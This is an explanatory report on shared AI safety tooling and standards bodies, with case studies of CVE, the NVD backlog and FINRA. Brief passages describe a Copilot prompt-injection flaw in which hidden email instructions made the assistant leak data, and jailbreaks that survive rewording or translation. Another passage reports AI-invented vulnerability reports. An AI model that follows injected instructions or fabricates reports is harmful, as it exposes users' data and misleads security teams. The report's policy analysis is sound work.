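# Public-private standards bodies for AI safety tools

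## What a standards body for AI safety tools would do

A standards body is an organisation that writes and updates agreed technical rules, methods or tools for others to use. The best known is probably the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has more than 24,000 standards (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023, *Repurposing the Wheel*). Several proposals would set up a similar body for AI safety. Governments, AI companies and civil society groups would run it together, and developers would use a shared set of safety tools instead of each building their own. Some organisations already do parts of this work for AI, and others have done similar work in software security, finance, nuclear power and online safety.

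AI safety tools are the software, test sets, data and formats that people use to test AI systems, filter their inputs and outputs, or report their failures. An evaluation framework, for example, is software that runs tests on an AI model in a repeatable way and records the results. Inspect, a free framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lets a researcher write a test once and run it on many different models.

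A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The Virology Capabilities Test is a benchmark of 322 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments, and it includes original micrographs and photographs. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, wrote it to find out whether a model could help a malicious person do dangerous laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists it among the projects of a safety research fund that the Forum now manages. The Forum is a non-profit with six large AI companies as members. It focuses on frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

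A safety classifier is a model that labels text acceptable or unacceptable. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, checks a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply against a list of hazards and marks it safe or unsafe, and a developer can block whatever it marks unsafe. An incident-report format specifies the fields a failure report must contain, so that reports from different companies fit into one database. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. Severity also needs an agreed scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported a Forum proposal for a scale that would cover jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards.

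Standards can also cover written practices, which involve no software. INCITS 594, a draft from a US committee for information technology standards, sets out a framework for managing the risks specific to frontier AI. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), cited it to a House subcommittee as an example of current work to standardise the documents in which developers explain how they handle severe risks.

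Much of this list fits the definition of a standard that the White House's Office of Management and Budget gives federal agencies (OMB 2016). The definition includes test methods and formats for exchanging information as well as rules about products, but not codes of ethics. Working software is a slightly awkward fit, because a program carries out a test method but is not itself the method. Engineers use a separate term, "reference implementation", for working software that shows how to carry out a standard and that others can use as it is.

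### Four jobs that proposals merge

Proposals for a standards body often fail to distinguish four jobs: writing specifications, maintaining shared tools, testing particular systems, and enforcing rules. For the virology benchmark, a specification might require developers to measure how much a new model helps with virus experiments, and set the test conditions and the way to report the score. Maintaining the tool means correcting bad questions, keeping the answers out of training data, and making sure the scoring software works with the next generation of models. Testing means running the questions on one company's unreleased model and scoring the answers. Enforcement requires the power to act on that score, for instance by delaying the release.

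These jobs call for different people. A committee of experts can write a specification and then has little to do until the next revision, but a tool needs paid engineers for as long as anyone uses it. Testers see trade secrets, so a company will not want its competitors involved. Enforcement needs the backing of a statute or contract, which technical skill cannot replace. People who work on standards call much of the third job conformity assessment, which Narayanan and colleagues describe as showing by testing, inspection, auditing, certification or accreditation that a product meets its requirements. A third-party auditor, which is independent of the developer whose systems or practices it checks, does this kind of work and need not have written the standard.

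Even careful work merges these roles. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) listed eight functions that international institutions might perform for AI, with setting standards, supporting their implementation and monitoring compliance as three separate items. But monitoring compliance covered both evaluating systems and issuing licences, which combines testing with enforcement, and the "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that the paper sketched would set standards, help developers implement them and possibly monitor compliance. The paper's models were international agencies such as the one for civil aviation. It also found that ISO and its sister body for electrical standards had begun writing AI standards by 2023, but that there was little oversight, certification or implementation support, the function to which shared tooling mostly belongs.

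One reason to separate enforcing rules from helping companies meet them is that a company that fears a fine is less likely to ask for help. One organisation can do both jobs, but only if it deliberately keeps them apart. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets and enforces workplace safety rules, partly solves this problem with a compliance assistance service. Speakers at the workshops behind the report by Narayanan and colleagues explained that the service pauses enforcement while it helps an organisation meet the rules.

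The Frontier Model Forum (2026) made a similar argument about failures and threats in an issue brief. It distinguished information sharing, which pools knowledge about a risk and is often voluntary, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification. A mechanism that tries to do both may end up too broad to act on or too narrow for oversight. The distinction seems right, even though the Forum's members are companies that would have to file the reports and have an interest in keeping informal channels free of legal duties. An engineer who can warn a counterpart at another company within the hour should not have to fill in a regulator's form first.

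Each of the three sectors would contribute something the others lack. *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), from the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual American division of labour, in which private organisations write the standards and federal agencies contribute their requirements and technical experts, then cite the results in regulations and purchasing. Governments can also fund work that no company wants to pay for, and test designers may need their classified knowledge about weapons. Industry has the models, the engineers who run them and the records of what went wrong. Without its cooperation, a shared tool could easily fail to work on the systems that matter.

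Civil society (non-profits, academics and groups that speak for the public) would supply people who have no product to sell. SecureBio's virology benchmark, for example, would be less convincing if it came from a company whose own model had to take it. The main difficulty for these groups is money and time. OMB tells agencies to consider fee structures and modes of participation when they judge a standards body, because these can keep out small firms and public interest groups. Serving on a committee that meets for years is much harder for a charity with six staff than for a company with a standards department.

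### Where the idea came from

NIST's 2019 plan may be the first text to propose a jointly maintained toolkit for AI safety, though earlier proposals may well exist. An executive order of February 2019 had directed the agency to plan for federal work on AI standards "and related tools". The tools NIST listed included data sets in standardised formats, testing methods, metrics, benchmarks, testbeds (controlled settings for trying out systems) and auditing tools. NIST recommended that the government "support and expand public-private partnerships" to develop and use both standards and tools, and suggested open-source projects as one way to do this.

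NIST's recommendations cover most of what such a body would do, but they don't make any single body responsible for maintaining the tools. NIST envisaged federal staff taking part in many existing standards organisations, with involvement ranging from monitoring to leading. It was also concerned that a standard introduced too early may not reflect the technology, while one introduced too late arrives after the market has been built around something else.

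In 2023, Narayanan and colleagues gave two reasons why AI standards were developing slowly. Experts had no agreed definition of AI, which made common measures hard to devise. The technology was also changing so fast, and varied so much between applications, that a standard for one system design might not stay useful for long. Both problems affect documents more than software, which maintainers can update every week, and this is part of the appeal of a standards body that maintains tools.

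The companies took up the idea in July 2023, under some pressure from the White House. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a set of voluntary commitments on 21 July, according to *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) from the American National Standards Institute, which coordinates private standards work in the United States. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments. In the second, the companies agreed to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" through which they could develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. They also agreed to engage closely with governments, civil society and academia "as appropriate", but did not promise them a vote. Eight more companies made voluntary commitments in September,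 according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Five days after the July signing, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2023), they promised technical evaluations and benchmarks and a "public library of solutions" to support industry standards. CNN reported that the companies planned to put their evaluations and benchmarks in this library for anyone to use. As announced, the Forum would maintain shared tools.

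Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024, bringing its membership to six, according to the Forum's own list of milestones. Members have to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, so no university, charity or government agency can join. Its board consists of one employee from each member company. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025. It has produced issue briefs and technical reports on subjects such as biosafety thresholds and third-party assessments. These come closest to the first of the four jobs, though they are guidance and not formal standards.

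The Forum's annual report mentions no public library. The closest thing to one is the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund financed by the four founding companies and several philanthropies. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. The fund has paid for tools, including a set of about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons. But a grant only pays to build a tool, and someone still has to maintain it after the grant runs out.

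In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to privately share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that they had used it to exchange details of security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. If the account is accurate, competitors will share quite sensitive safety material when the group is small and their lawyers have approved the terms. Nobody outside the group gets the jailbreak collections, including smaller developers who could use them. By September 2026 three of the Forum's founders were planning another body, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

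### Who pays for a shared tool

Developers can save money by sharing safety tools, but sharing tends not to happen by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that twenty developers each need a tool that tests models for dangerous capabilities. If each builds its own for $2 million, they spend $40 million in total. A shared tool costs $6 million to build, because it has to work with everyone's systems, and each developer spends another $0.2 million to integrate it. The total is $10 million, which saves the group $30 million. If the developers split the $6 million evenly, each pays $0.5 million, including integration, instead of $2 million.

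Each developer can do better still by not paying its share. If the other nineteen fund the tool without it, the developer that stays out spends only the $0.2 million on integration and saves $0.3 million. The other nineteen each pay about $16,000 more, which is hardly worth arguing over. But all twenty can reason the same way, and if they all do, nobody funds the tool and each spends $2 million on its own.

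Economists call something like this tool a public good. One developer's use leaves no less of it for the rest, and once the code is open there is no practical way to keep out those who did not pay. Taking the benefit without paying is free-riding. How far it can go before the project collapses depends on the number of developers who still pay. With *k* of them, each spends 6/*k* + 0.2 million dollars:

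| Developers paying | Cost to each payer | Cost to each free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.50m | – |
| 10 | $0.80m | $0.20m |
| 4 | $1.70m | $0.20m |
| 3 | $2.20m | $0.20m |

If only three developers were paying for the shared tool, each would be better off building its own for $2 million, so they would give up. With four, none has a reason to leave, because one departure would end the project and the leaver would be back to spending $2 million on its own tool. A shared tool may therefore be possible without compulsion, but a few developers could end up paying for sixteen others. Every developer will hope to be among the sixteen, so a long wait for someone else to go first is likely.

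Restricting the tool to those who pay would remove the free-riders, and the Forum's private channel works roughly this way. This is a poor remedy for safety tools because the public has an interest in every developer running the test, and the developers most likely to skip it are those that would not pay for it.

The example also makes sharing look better than it is in some respects. It treats the $6 million as a one-time expense, but tests for frontier models become less useful over time. Meserole told Congress that many public benchmarks for hacking ability are close to saturation, the point at which models score too highly for the results to be informative. New tests must therefore be paid for regularly, and each time there is a temptation to let others pay. Sharing also creates the risk of a common blind spot. Twenty separate tools would have different flaws, so a dangerous model that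 gets past one may be caught by another, but a flaw in a shared tool affects everyone's testing. Narayanan and colleagues made a related point when they recommended that anyone assessing AI risks should examine how systems depend on one another. A shared tool is probably still far cheaper, but some of the $30 million should be spent on checking it.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Paying for a tool does not ensure that developers will use it. Uptake is the extent to which developers use a tool or follow a practice. It differs from endorsement because developers can praise a tool, even a free one, without using it. Most standards start out voluntary, and they can gain force in several ways.

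The most direct way to give a standard legal force is for a regulator to write a rule that requires companies to meet it. A private document then has the force of law. This saves the regulator from writing the technical detail itself, which can be a lot of work. Presenters at workshops run by Narayanan and colleagues said that a workplace safety rule takes 10 to 12 years to make. However, the rule may point to an edition of the standard that has since been replaced. OMB tells agencies to review such references to keep them current, but a review every few years would lag behind AI models that change every few months.

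A government agency that buys AI systems can make meeting a standard a condition of the contract. A company that wants the contract will then comply even if no law requires it to, and it may find it easier to sell the same compliant product to everyone.

Insurers can refuse to cover a company that does not follow a standard, or charge it more. When somebody sues over a harm, a judge or jury may have to decide whether the company took reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what reasonable care looks like. Some proposals would also give companies that follow a standard a safe harbour, a rule that protects them from some legal liability. Customers can also ask companies to follow a standard. Narayanan and colleagues note that LEED, a voluntary standard for environmentally sustainable buildings, spread widely in North America.

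None of these routes pays for the tool. A law that requires twenty developers to run a shared test guarantees its use, but does not provide the $6 million unless it also introduces a fee or a public budget.

In the United States, the first two routes come with a long-standing preference for private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs federal agencies to use private standards where they can, and OMB's Circular A-119 sets out how. In both regulation and purchasing, an agency must choose a voluntary consensus standard over one that the government writes for its own use, except where that would be "inconsistent with applicable law or otherwise impractical". An agency that uses a government standard instead must report its reasons. The preference is limited because "impractical" includes any case in which the private standard would not meet the agency's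 needs, and the agency makes that judgement itself. The circular puts no duty on companies, but it gives a body writing AI safety standards in the United States a ready path into federal rules, provided that it qualifies as a voluntary consensus body.

To qualify, a body must be open to interested parties, be balanced enough that no single interest dominates, provide due process and a route of appeal, and decide by consensus, which OMB defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may use another standard, including one from a closed industry group. OMB also prefers performance standards, which set the required result and let the company choose the method. For example, a performance standard could require a model to refuse a certain share of dangerous requests without requiring every developer to install a particular classifier.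 A body that mainly produces tools may therefore do better to offer them as one acceptable way of meeting a requirement.

Openness and balance also matter in competition law. Contreras (2019) describes a lawsuit by the testing company NSS Labs against a group that sets standards for testing anti-malware software, in which the security company Symantec was a principal member. A 2004 Act shields standards organisations with open and balanced procedures from the harshest form of antitrust liability, under which courts condemn conduct without weighing its effects. The group asked the court to dismiss the claims on that basis. In June 2019 the Department of Justice opposed dismissal, arguing that whether the group met the Act's conditions was a question of fact still to be settled.

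The Frontier Model Forum would have trouble passing the same test on its own because its membership and board consist entirely of AI companies. But it can take its work to a committee with open procedures, and the resulting text could qualify for the federal preference even if the companies wrote the first draft.

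## How the CVE programme keeps a shared catalogue of software flaws

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which began in 1999, is a public catalogue that gives each security flaw it lists its own number. The US government funds it, a non-profit runs it, and several hundred companies and other organisations write the entries. It is one of the closest things in software security to a safety tool that government and industry maintain together.

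Before 1999 every maker of security tools had its own names for flaws. For example, phf, a phone-book program that came with early web servers, had a hole that let an outsider run commands on the machine. The emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University covered it in advisory CA-96.06, while the security company ISS called it http-cgi-phf. Martin, Christey and Baker called the general situation a "cacophony of naming methods" in *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*.

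Steven Christey ran into the problem at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, when he compared scanners, the programs that search computers for known flaws. Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009) reports that one scanner supposedly covered 400 flaws and another 200, but both checked for about the same number of distinct flaws. A buyer could not have worked this out from the vendors' lists.

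Mann and Christey proposed a common list at a workshop in January 1999. Their paper, *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (1999), presented it as a way for separate databases to exchange data. MITRE launched the list that September with 321 entries and a 19-member editorial board, according to the CVE Program's *History*. The phf hole became CVE-1999-0067. Using the list took very little work, because a company could keep its own database, names and advice, and add one column for the CVE number.

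### One flaw from report to patch

A 2021 flaw in Log4j, a free component that many Java programs use to write logs, shows who does what. If an attacker got a program to log a certain kind of text, Log4j would fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

On 24 November 2021, Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team privately reported the Log4j flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the software. Apache is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers within an agreed scope, usually its own products. Apache confirmed the flaw, reserved the number CVE-2021-44228 and prepared a fix. It published the record on 10 December, with a description, the affected versions and links to further information.

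Published records then went to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. At the time, its analysts aimed to "enrich" every record with a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. The score runs from 0 to 10 (the Log4j flaw scored 10) and depends on factors such as how complex the attack is and what access the attacker needs first.

Scanner companies then wrote checks for the flaw, so that a hospital or bank could list the machines that still ran an old version, but its own administrators had to install the new version. Apache's first fix was incomplete in some configurations, and the remaining flaw got a separate number, CVE-2021-45046.

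Vectra AI's *CVE explained*, a guide from a security company, gives the same order of steps for flaws in general, except that a finder can also report directly to MITRE. Of the four jobs a standards body might do, the programme does two, writing a specification (what a record must contain) and maintaining a shared tool (the catalogue). It doesn't test products, and it cannot make anyone install a patch.

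### Who pays, who runs it and who assigns the numbers

Only the US government has ever funded the programme, according to *CVE at a Crossroads*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The money now comes through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. MITRE operates the programme under contract.

A 24-member board advises MITRE, which has the final say (CSO Online, *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, 2026). The attendance list in the board's January 2026 minutes includes people from Microsoft, Cisco, Panasonic, GitHub, CISA and NIST, as well as several with no employer listed (CVE Board, 2026). The board has a much wider membership than the Frontier Model Forum's board, but less power.

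The numbering authorities do most of the programme's daily work. By May 2026 there were about 510 of them in 42 countries, including over 90 in Europe, according to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Most are vendors that number flaws in their own products. Vendors suit this role because they know their code and have to write the fix anyway. Passbolt, which makes a password manager and became a numbering authority in December 2026, said it would now depend less on another organisation when preparing disclosures.

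A vendor also has an interest in publishing fewer and milder records. Kapko (2026), in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products*, raised the question of trust when Flock, which makes surveillance cameras and licence plate readers, gained this authority. As a partial safeguard, some authorities, including the security company VulnCheck, act as a last resort and number flaws that no other authority has claimed.

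Some vendors err in the other direction. The Linux project became a numbering authority in February 2024 and began assigning numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from a research institute. The yearly totals therefore reflect the habits of those who assign numbers as well as the state of software. Epoch AI's monthly counts add up as follows:

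| Year | CVE records published |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 14,287 |
| 2022 | 24,647 |
| 2024 | 39,718 |
| 2025 | 47,801 |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 |

The 2026 figure is already larger than those for 2024 and 2025 combined.

### How the numbers came into general use

Security companies announced compatible products as soon as the list came out, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000). But the toolmaker Marcus Ranum, quoted in Doty's mailing-list message *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (1999), was less keen. He would have had to add more than 500 entries to the list to cover his product's alerts, and he probably would not assign his team to do it without "a huge demand for it". He suspected that other vendors would wait too.

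The demand came partly from government buyers. In *Use of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Vulnerability Naming Scheme*, an early piece of NIST guidance, Mell and Grance advised federal agencies to give weight to CVE compatibility when buying security products. Shostack's *Happy Birthday, CVE!* reports that MITRE's compatibility programme included over 230 products and services by about 2006. Each new compatible product made CVE numbers more useful to everyone else, because a scanner's findings could then go straight into another company's patching software.

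The catalogue had no legal force until November 2021, when CISA issued a directive ordering federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw on its list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities by a set date. A flaw can go on this list only if it has a CVE number, attackers are already using it and there is a clear remedy. CISA added the Log4j flaw on 10 December 2021 and gave agencies until 24 December to fix it. The list had 1,587 entries at the start of May 2026 (Gamblin, 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*), so the orders apply to a tiny share of the catalogue.

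CVE numbers had been in use for 22 years when the directive was issued. The directive made agencies patch faster, but toolmakers had already adopted CVE because the cost was low and their customers wanted tools that worked together.

### The April 2025 funding scare

On Tuesday 15 April 2025, a MITRE vice president, Yosry Barsoum, warned the Board that the contract to run CVE would expire the next day. In a memo quoted by Virginia Business, he predicted "deterioration of national vulnerability databases and advisories" if there was a break in service. CISA extended the contract that night, Nextgov/FCW reported in *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension was for 11 months.

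Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, later disputed the usual account, blaming contract administration and denying that money had been short. Whatever the cause, the operator's contract came within hours of lapsing, which would have interrupted a catalogue that security teams worldwide depend on.

Most of the proposed remedies would reduce the programme's dependence on a single government. One Board member announced a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over the work, and Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised numbering system, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a global catalogue with money and staff from many countries. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped.

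CISA argued for keeping control. Andersen, in *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, made the agency's case in September 2025.

A backup catalogue can bring back the problem CVE solved. If a European system and an American one each number the same flaw, somebody has to keep a table that matches them. The EU's own vulnerability database avoids this by building on CVE numbers, so it still depends on CVE. In November 2025 ENISA took a larger role in the programme by becoming a "Root", which supervises a group of numbering authorities. CSO Online nevertheless reported talk of amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE.

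The immediate danger of losing funding has passed. The January 2026 minutes show that the Board was assured there would be no sudden loss of funding in March. Sources told CSO Online that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract, and that CVE appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a Board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said the programme had previously competed for leftover money. The Foundation began to reconsider its plans.

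The terms of MITRE's contract with the US government are secret. A Board member has asked repeatedly to see the contract, and MITRE has refused, so the people who advise on the programme can't check what it costs or how firm the government's commitment is. The US government is still the only funder.

Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) described a planned addition to Congress's annual defence bill that would place CVE within CISA by law. A 15-member board would set policy, with permanent seats for CISA, NIST and the top-level CVE authorities and rotating seats for industry, academia, researchers and foreign governments. Moira Bergen, a Democratic committee aide, said CISA has authority to run the programme but no specific duty to, which makes it harder for Congress to hold the agency to account.

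The House Rules Committee cleared a CVE amendment for consideration on 29 June, according to runZero (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA officials warned in August against rules that would limit the programme's ability to adapt. Board members had raised a similar concern about an earlier draft in January and said that, as far as they knew, nobody had consulted the programme.

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

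CVE numbering has kept up with the growth in reports, but the NVD fell behind on enriching the records in early 2024. It has not caught up, even though its staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to NIST (2026). Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026 that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

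That month NIST stopped trying to enrich every record and began to focus on priority cases, such as flaws in critical software and those that attackers already use. Other records still appear in the database but have no date for enrichment, and NIST moved the whole backlog from before March into the same category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the numbering authority had supplied one, so many flaws now have only the vendor's own score.

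Numbering authorities then tripled their monthly output, from 5,649 records in April 2026 to 17,223 in November. At its 2025 pace of about 3,500 a month, NIST could enrich only a fifth of November's records.

AI contributed little to the first part of this growth. Gamblin found that GitHub, a site where programmers share code, accounted for more than half of the increase between early 2025 and early 2026, because it was assigning CVE numbers to old advisories that lacked them. AI-found flaws made up less than 1% of the total through April. But Gamblin expected GitHub to publish fewer than 8,000 records from May to December, and the whole programme has published about 89,000 in that time, so the later growth must have had a different main cause.

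AI is the most likely explanation. The count started to climb steeply around April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws by itself. By 22 May, Anthropic said it had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity bugs, though Epoch AI notes that not all of them were public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing both the pace of discovery and the types of flaw. Two forecasts for the year were too low. Gamblin's, made in May, was 65,632 records, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026), published on 19 November, cited one of 96,000.

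How much danger this adds is less clear. Gamblin estimated that under 1% of the new records from GitHub and VulnCheck needed immediate action, meaning attackers were already using the flaw or had more than a 10% estimated chance of doing so. But the new records aren't mainly trivial. About 46% of those published in November 2026 had a high or critical severity score, against 48% in January. Most of the flaws will probably never be used in an attack, but somebody has to find the ones that will, and NIST's analysts used to do much of the work this requires.

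AI also produces false reports. JFrog, a software security company, found that AI had invented 54 of 55 CVE entries from a single GitHub repository. The invented entries still reached the NVD, and one had the maximum severity score (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*).

In September 2026, CISA published a plan for better records, covering governance, participation, data infrastructure and content. Experts who spoke to Starks for *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (2026) liked the aims but doubted the details. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, objected that a growing share of new records lacks a machine-readable name for the affected software, and nothing in the plan would fix this. Without that name, a scanner can't easily match the record to a machine. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already measure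 many of its proposed signs of success but doesn't publish the figures.

In August, NIST asked the public how to rebuild the NVD for AI-driven discovery of flaws (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). The government has also started Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the handling of flaws that AI finds. Experts said the official promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

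Numbering and enrichment differ mostly in staffing. About 500 organisations assign numbers using their own employees, so capacity grows as more join. Enrichment depended on one office with a public budget. A body that maintained shared tests for AI models would be more like that office, because its work would require specialists and consistent judgement, and would grow with every new model.

### How far failures of AI models are like software flaws

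CVE depends on software flaws being discrete and fixable. Two people can usually settle whether they have found the same flaw because both can point to the same piece of code. Once the flaw is fixed, an old version contains it and a later one doesn't. The list of affected versions, the scanner's check and the patching deadline make sense only if flaws are both discrete and fixable.

The Linux project draws the line between bugs and vulnerabilities loosely. According to Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*, the commercial database VulnDB classed 311 disclosures from 2025 as not vulnerabilities. Some were only bugs that made a program unstable.

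Some failures of AI products fit the catalogue well. In June 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 for its Copilot assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to leak the recipient's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Such flaws arise where a model connects to email, files or other programs, and engineers can often block the particular route of attack. The programme had an AI working group by June 2025, and the CVE Board (2025) had discussed its strategy that January.

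A jailbreak is much harder to catalogue than a software flaw. Suppose a prompt gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. A user rewords it, translates it into Welsh or splits it over three messages, and it still works. Nobody can point to a line of code to decide whether this is one flaw or four. The prompt may also work only some of the time. If it succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts before retraining and 3 of 100 afterwards, the developer has made real progress, but an attacker who can try 100 times will probably still get through. Later training could also unintentionally raise the rate again.

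Apache could publish the details of the Log4j flaw once users had a fix to install. But if retraining only makes a jailbreak succeed less often, there may never be a safe time to publish the prompt. This is a reasonable argument for private exchange like that among the Frontier Model Forum's members.

A catalogue for AI might do better to number discrete things, such as incidents and test results. An incident happens on a certain date with a certain product, even if nobody can isolate its cause. A test result is discrete if it records the exact prompts, the model version and the success rate. Many organisations could assign these numbers, as they do for CVE. If developers numbered their own failures, the conflict of interest would be worse than in CVE, because outsiders can examine a camera they have bought but usually can't examine a model that runs on the developer's servers. A patching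 order would have to call for bringing a success rate below some figure rather than installing version 2.15. An agency could enforce that only with an agreed test, which someone would have to keep up to date.

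## FINRA and INPO, two industry bodies that police their members

Two American industry bodies have real power over their member companies, unlike the CVE programme, which can number a flaw but can't make anyone fix it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms, which buy and sell shares and other investments for customers. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear power stations. Each is paid for by its industry and works alongside a federal agency. FINRA relies on written rules and public penalties, while INPO relies on private inspections and on embarrassing chief executives in front of their peers.

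### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, often under a government agency's oversight. It is a Delaware corporation, according to *FINRA’s Sky Isn’t Falling (Just Yet)*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. Expulsion therefore shuts a firm out of the US securities markets, according to *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025), by the law firm Venable. Unlike a member of the Frontier Model Forum, a brokerage can't escape a strict rule by resigning.

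FINRA's members pay fees based on factors such as their revenue and how many brokers they employ. Fines go into a separate account with limits on their use, according to FINRA (2026), which reduces the temptation to balance the budget by fining firms. Critics worry more that FINRA will go easy on firms because their fees pay its staff's salaries.

To make a significant change to its rules, FINRA files a proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates investment markets. The SEC invites comments and then approves or rejects the change. FINRA's examiners visit firms and inspect their records. If they find a violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a FINRA hearing panel, which can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

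FINRA's board has 12 seats for public governors, 10 for people from the industry, and one for FINRA's chief executive. The board appoints the public governors from candidates nominated by its own committee. Its chair, Scott Curtis, is also chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*).

FINRA's public majority originated in a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly and that Nasdaq dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. The settlement required substantial independent representation in the association's governance.

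On 2 November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). The public share of those seats would fall from about 55% to between 42% and 47%, although the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, that professional staff control enforcement decisions, and that the board needs more industry expertise. The sale of Nasdaq did end one conflict of interest, but brokerages still fund FINRA and must follow its rules, so the main reason for a public majority seems to remain.

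### The restricted firm label

Rule 4111, in force since January 2022, lets FINRA designate a brokerage as a "restricted firm" if the firm and its brokers have much worse records than others of similar size. A restricted firm may have to lock money away in a special account, and that money can be used to compensate customers it has wronged. Since June 2023, the rules have also provided for labeling restricted firms on BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database.

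Each year FINRA assesses every firm's record as of 1 June, waiting at least 30 days to do the calculation so that firms can report recent events. It counts six kinds of warning sign, including settlements with customers, pending charges, and brokers who came from expelled firms. It divides each count by the number of people registered with the firm and compares the result with a threshold for firms of that size. A firm meets the test if at least two of the six rates reach their thresholds, but pending matters alone are not enough.

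FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Spartan Capital Securities, LLC* (2026) reports that Spartan had 110 registered people and 12 pending events, a rate of 0.109 against a threshold of 0.05. Spartan also had too many people from expelled firms. When a firm crosses the threshold, FINRA staff check whether the events point to a high risk. A firm that crosses it for the first time gets 30 business days to dismiss enough brokers to fall back below it, but may not lower its rate by hiring people with clean records.

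In March 2024, nine months after the public labels became possible, SLCG Economic Consulting searched BrokerCheck for them. *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024) reports that SLCG checked nearly 3,400 active firms and 12,500 inactive ones and found no labels. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that SLCG also identified at least 13 brokerages that should have had one. SLCG often supplies expert witnesses to investors who are suing, so it isn't neutral, but BrokerCheck is public and anyone can repeat the search.

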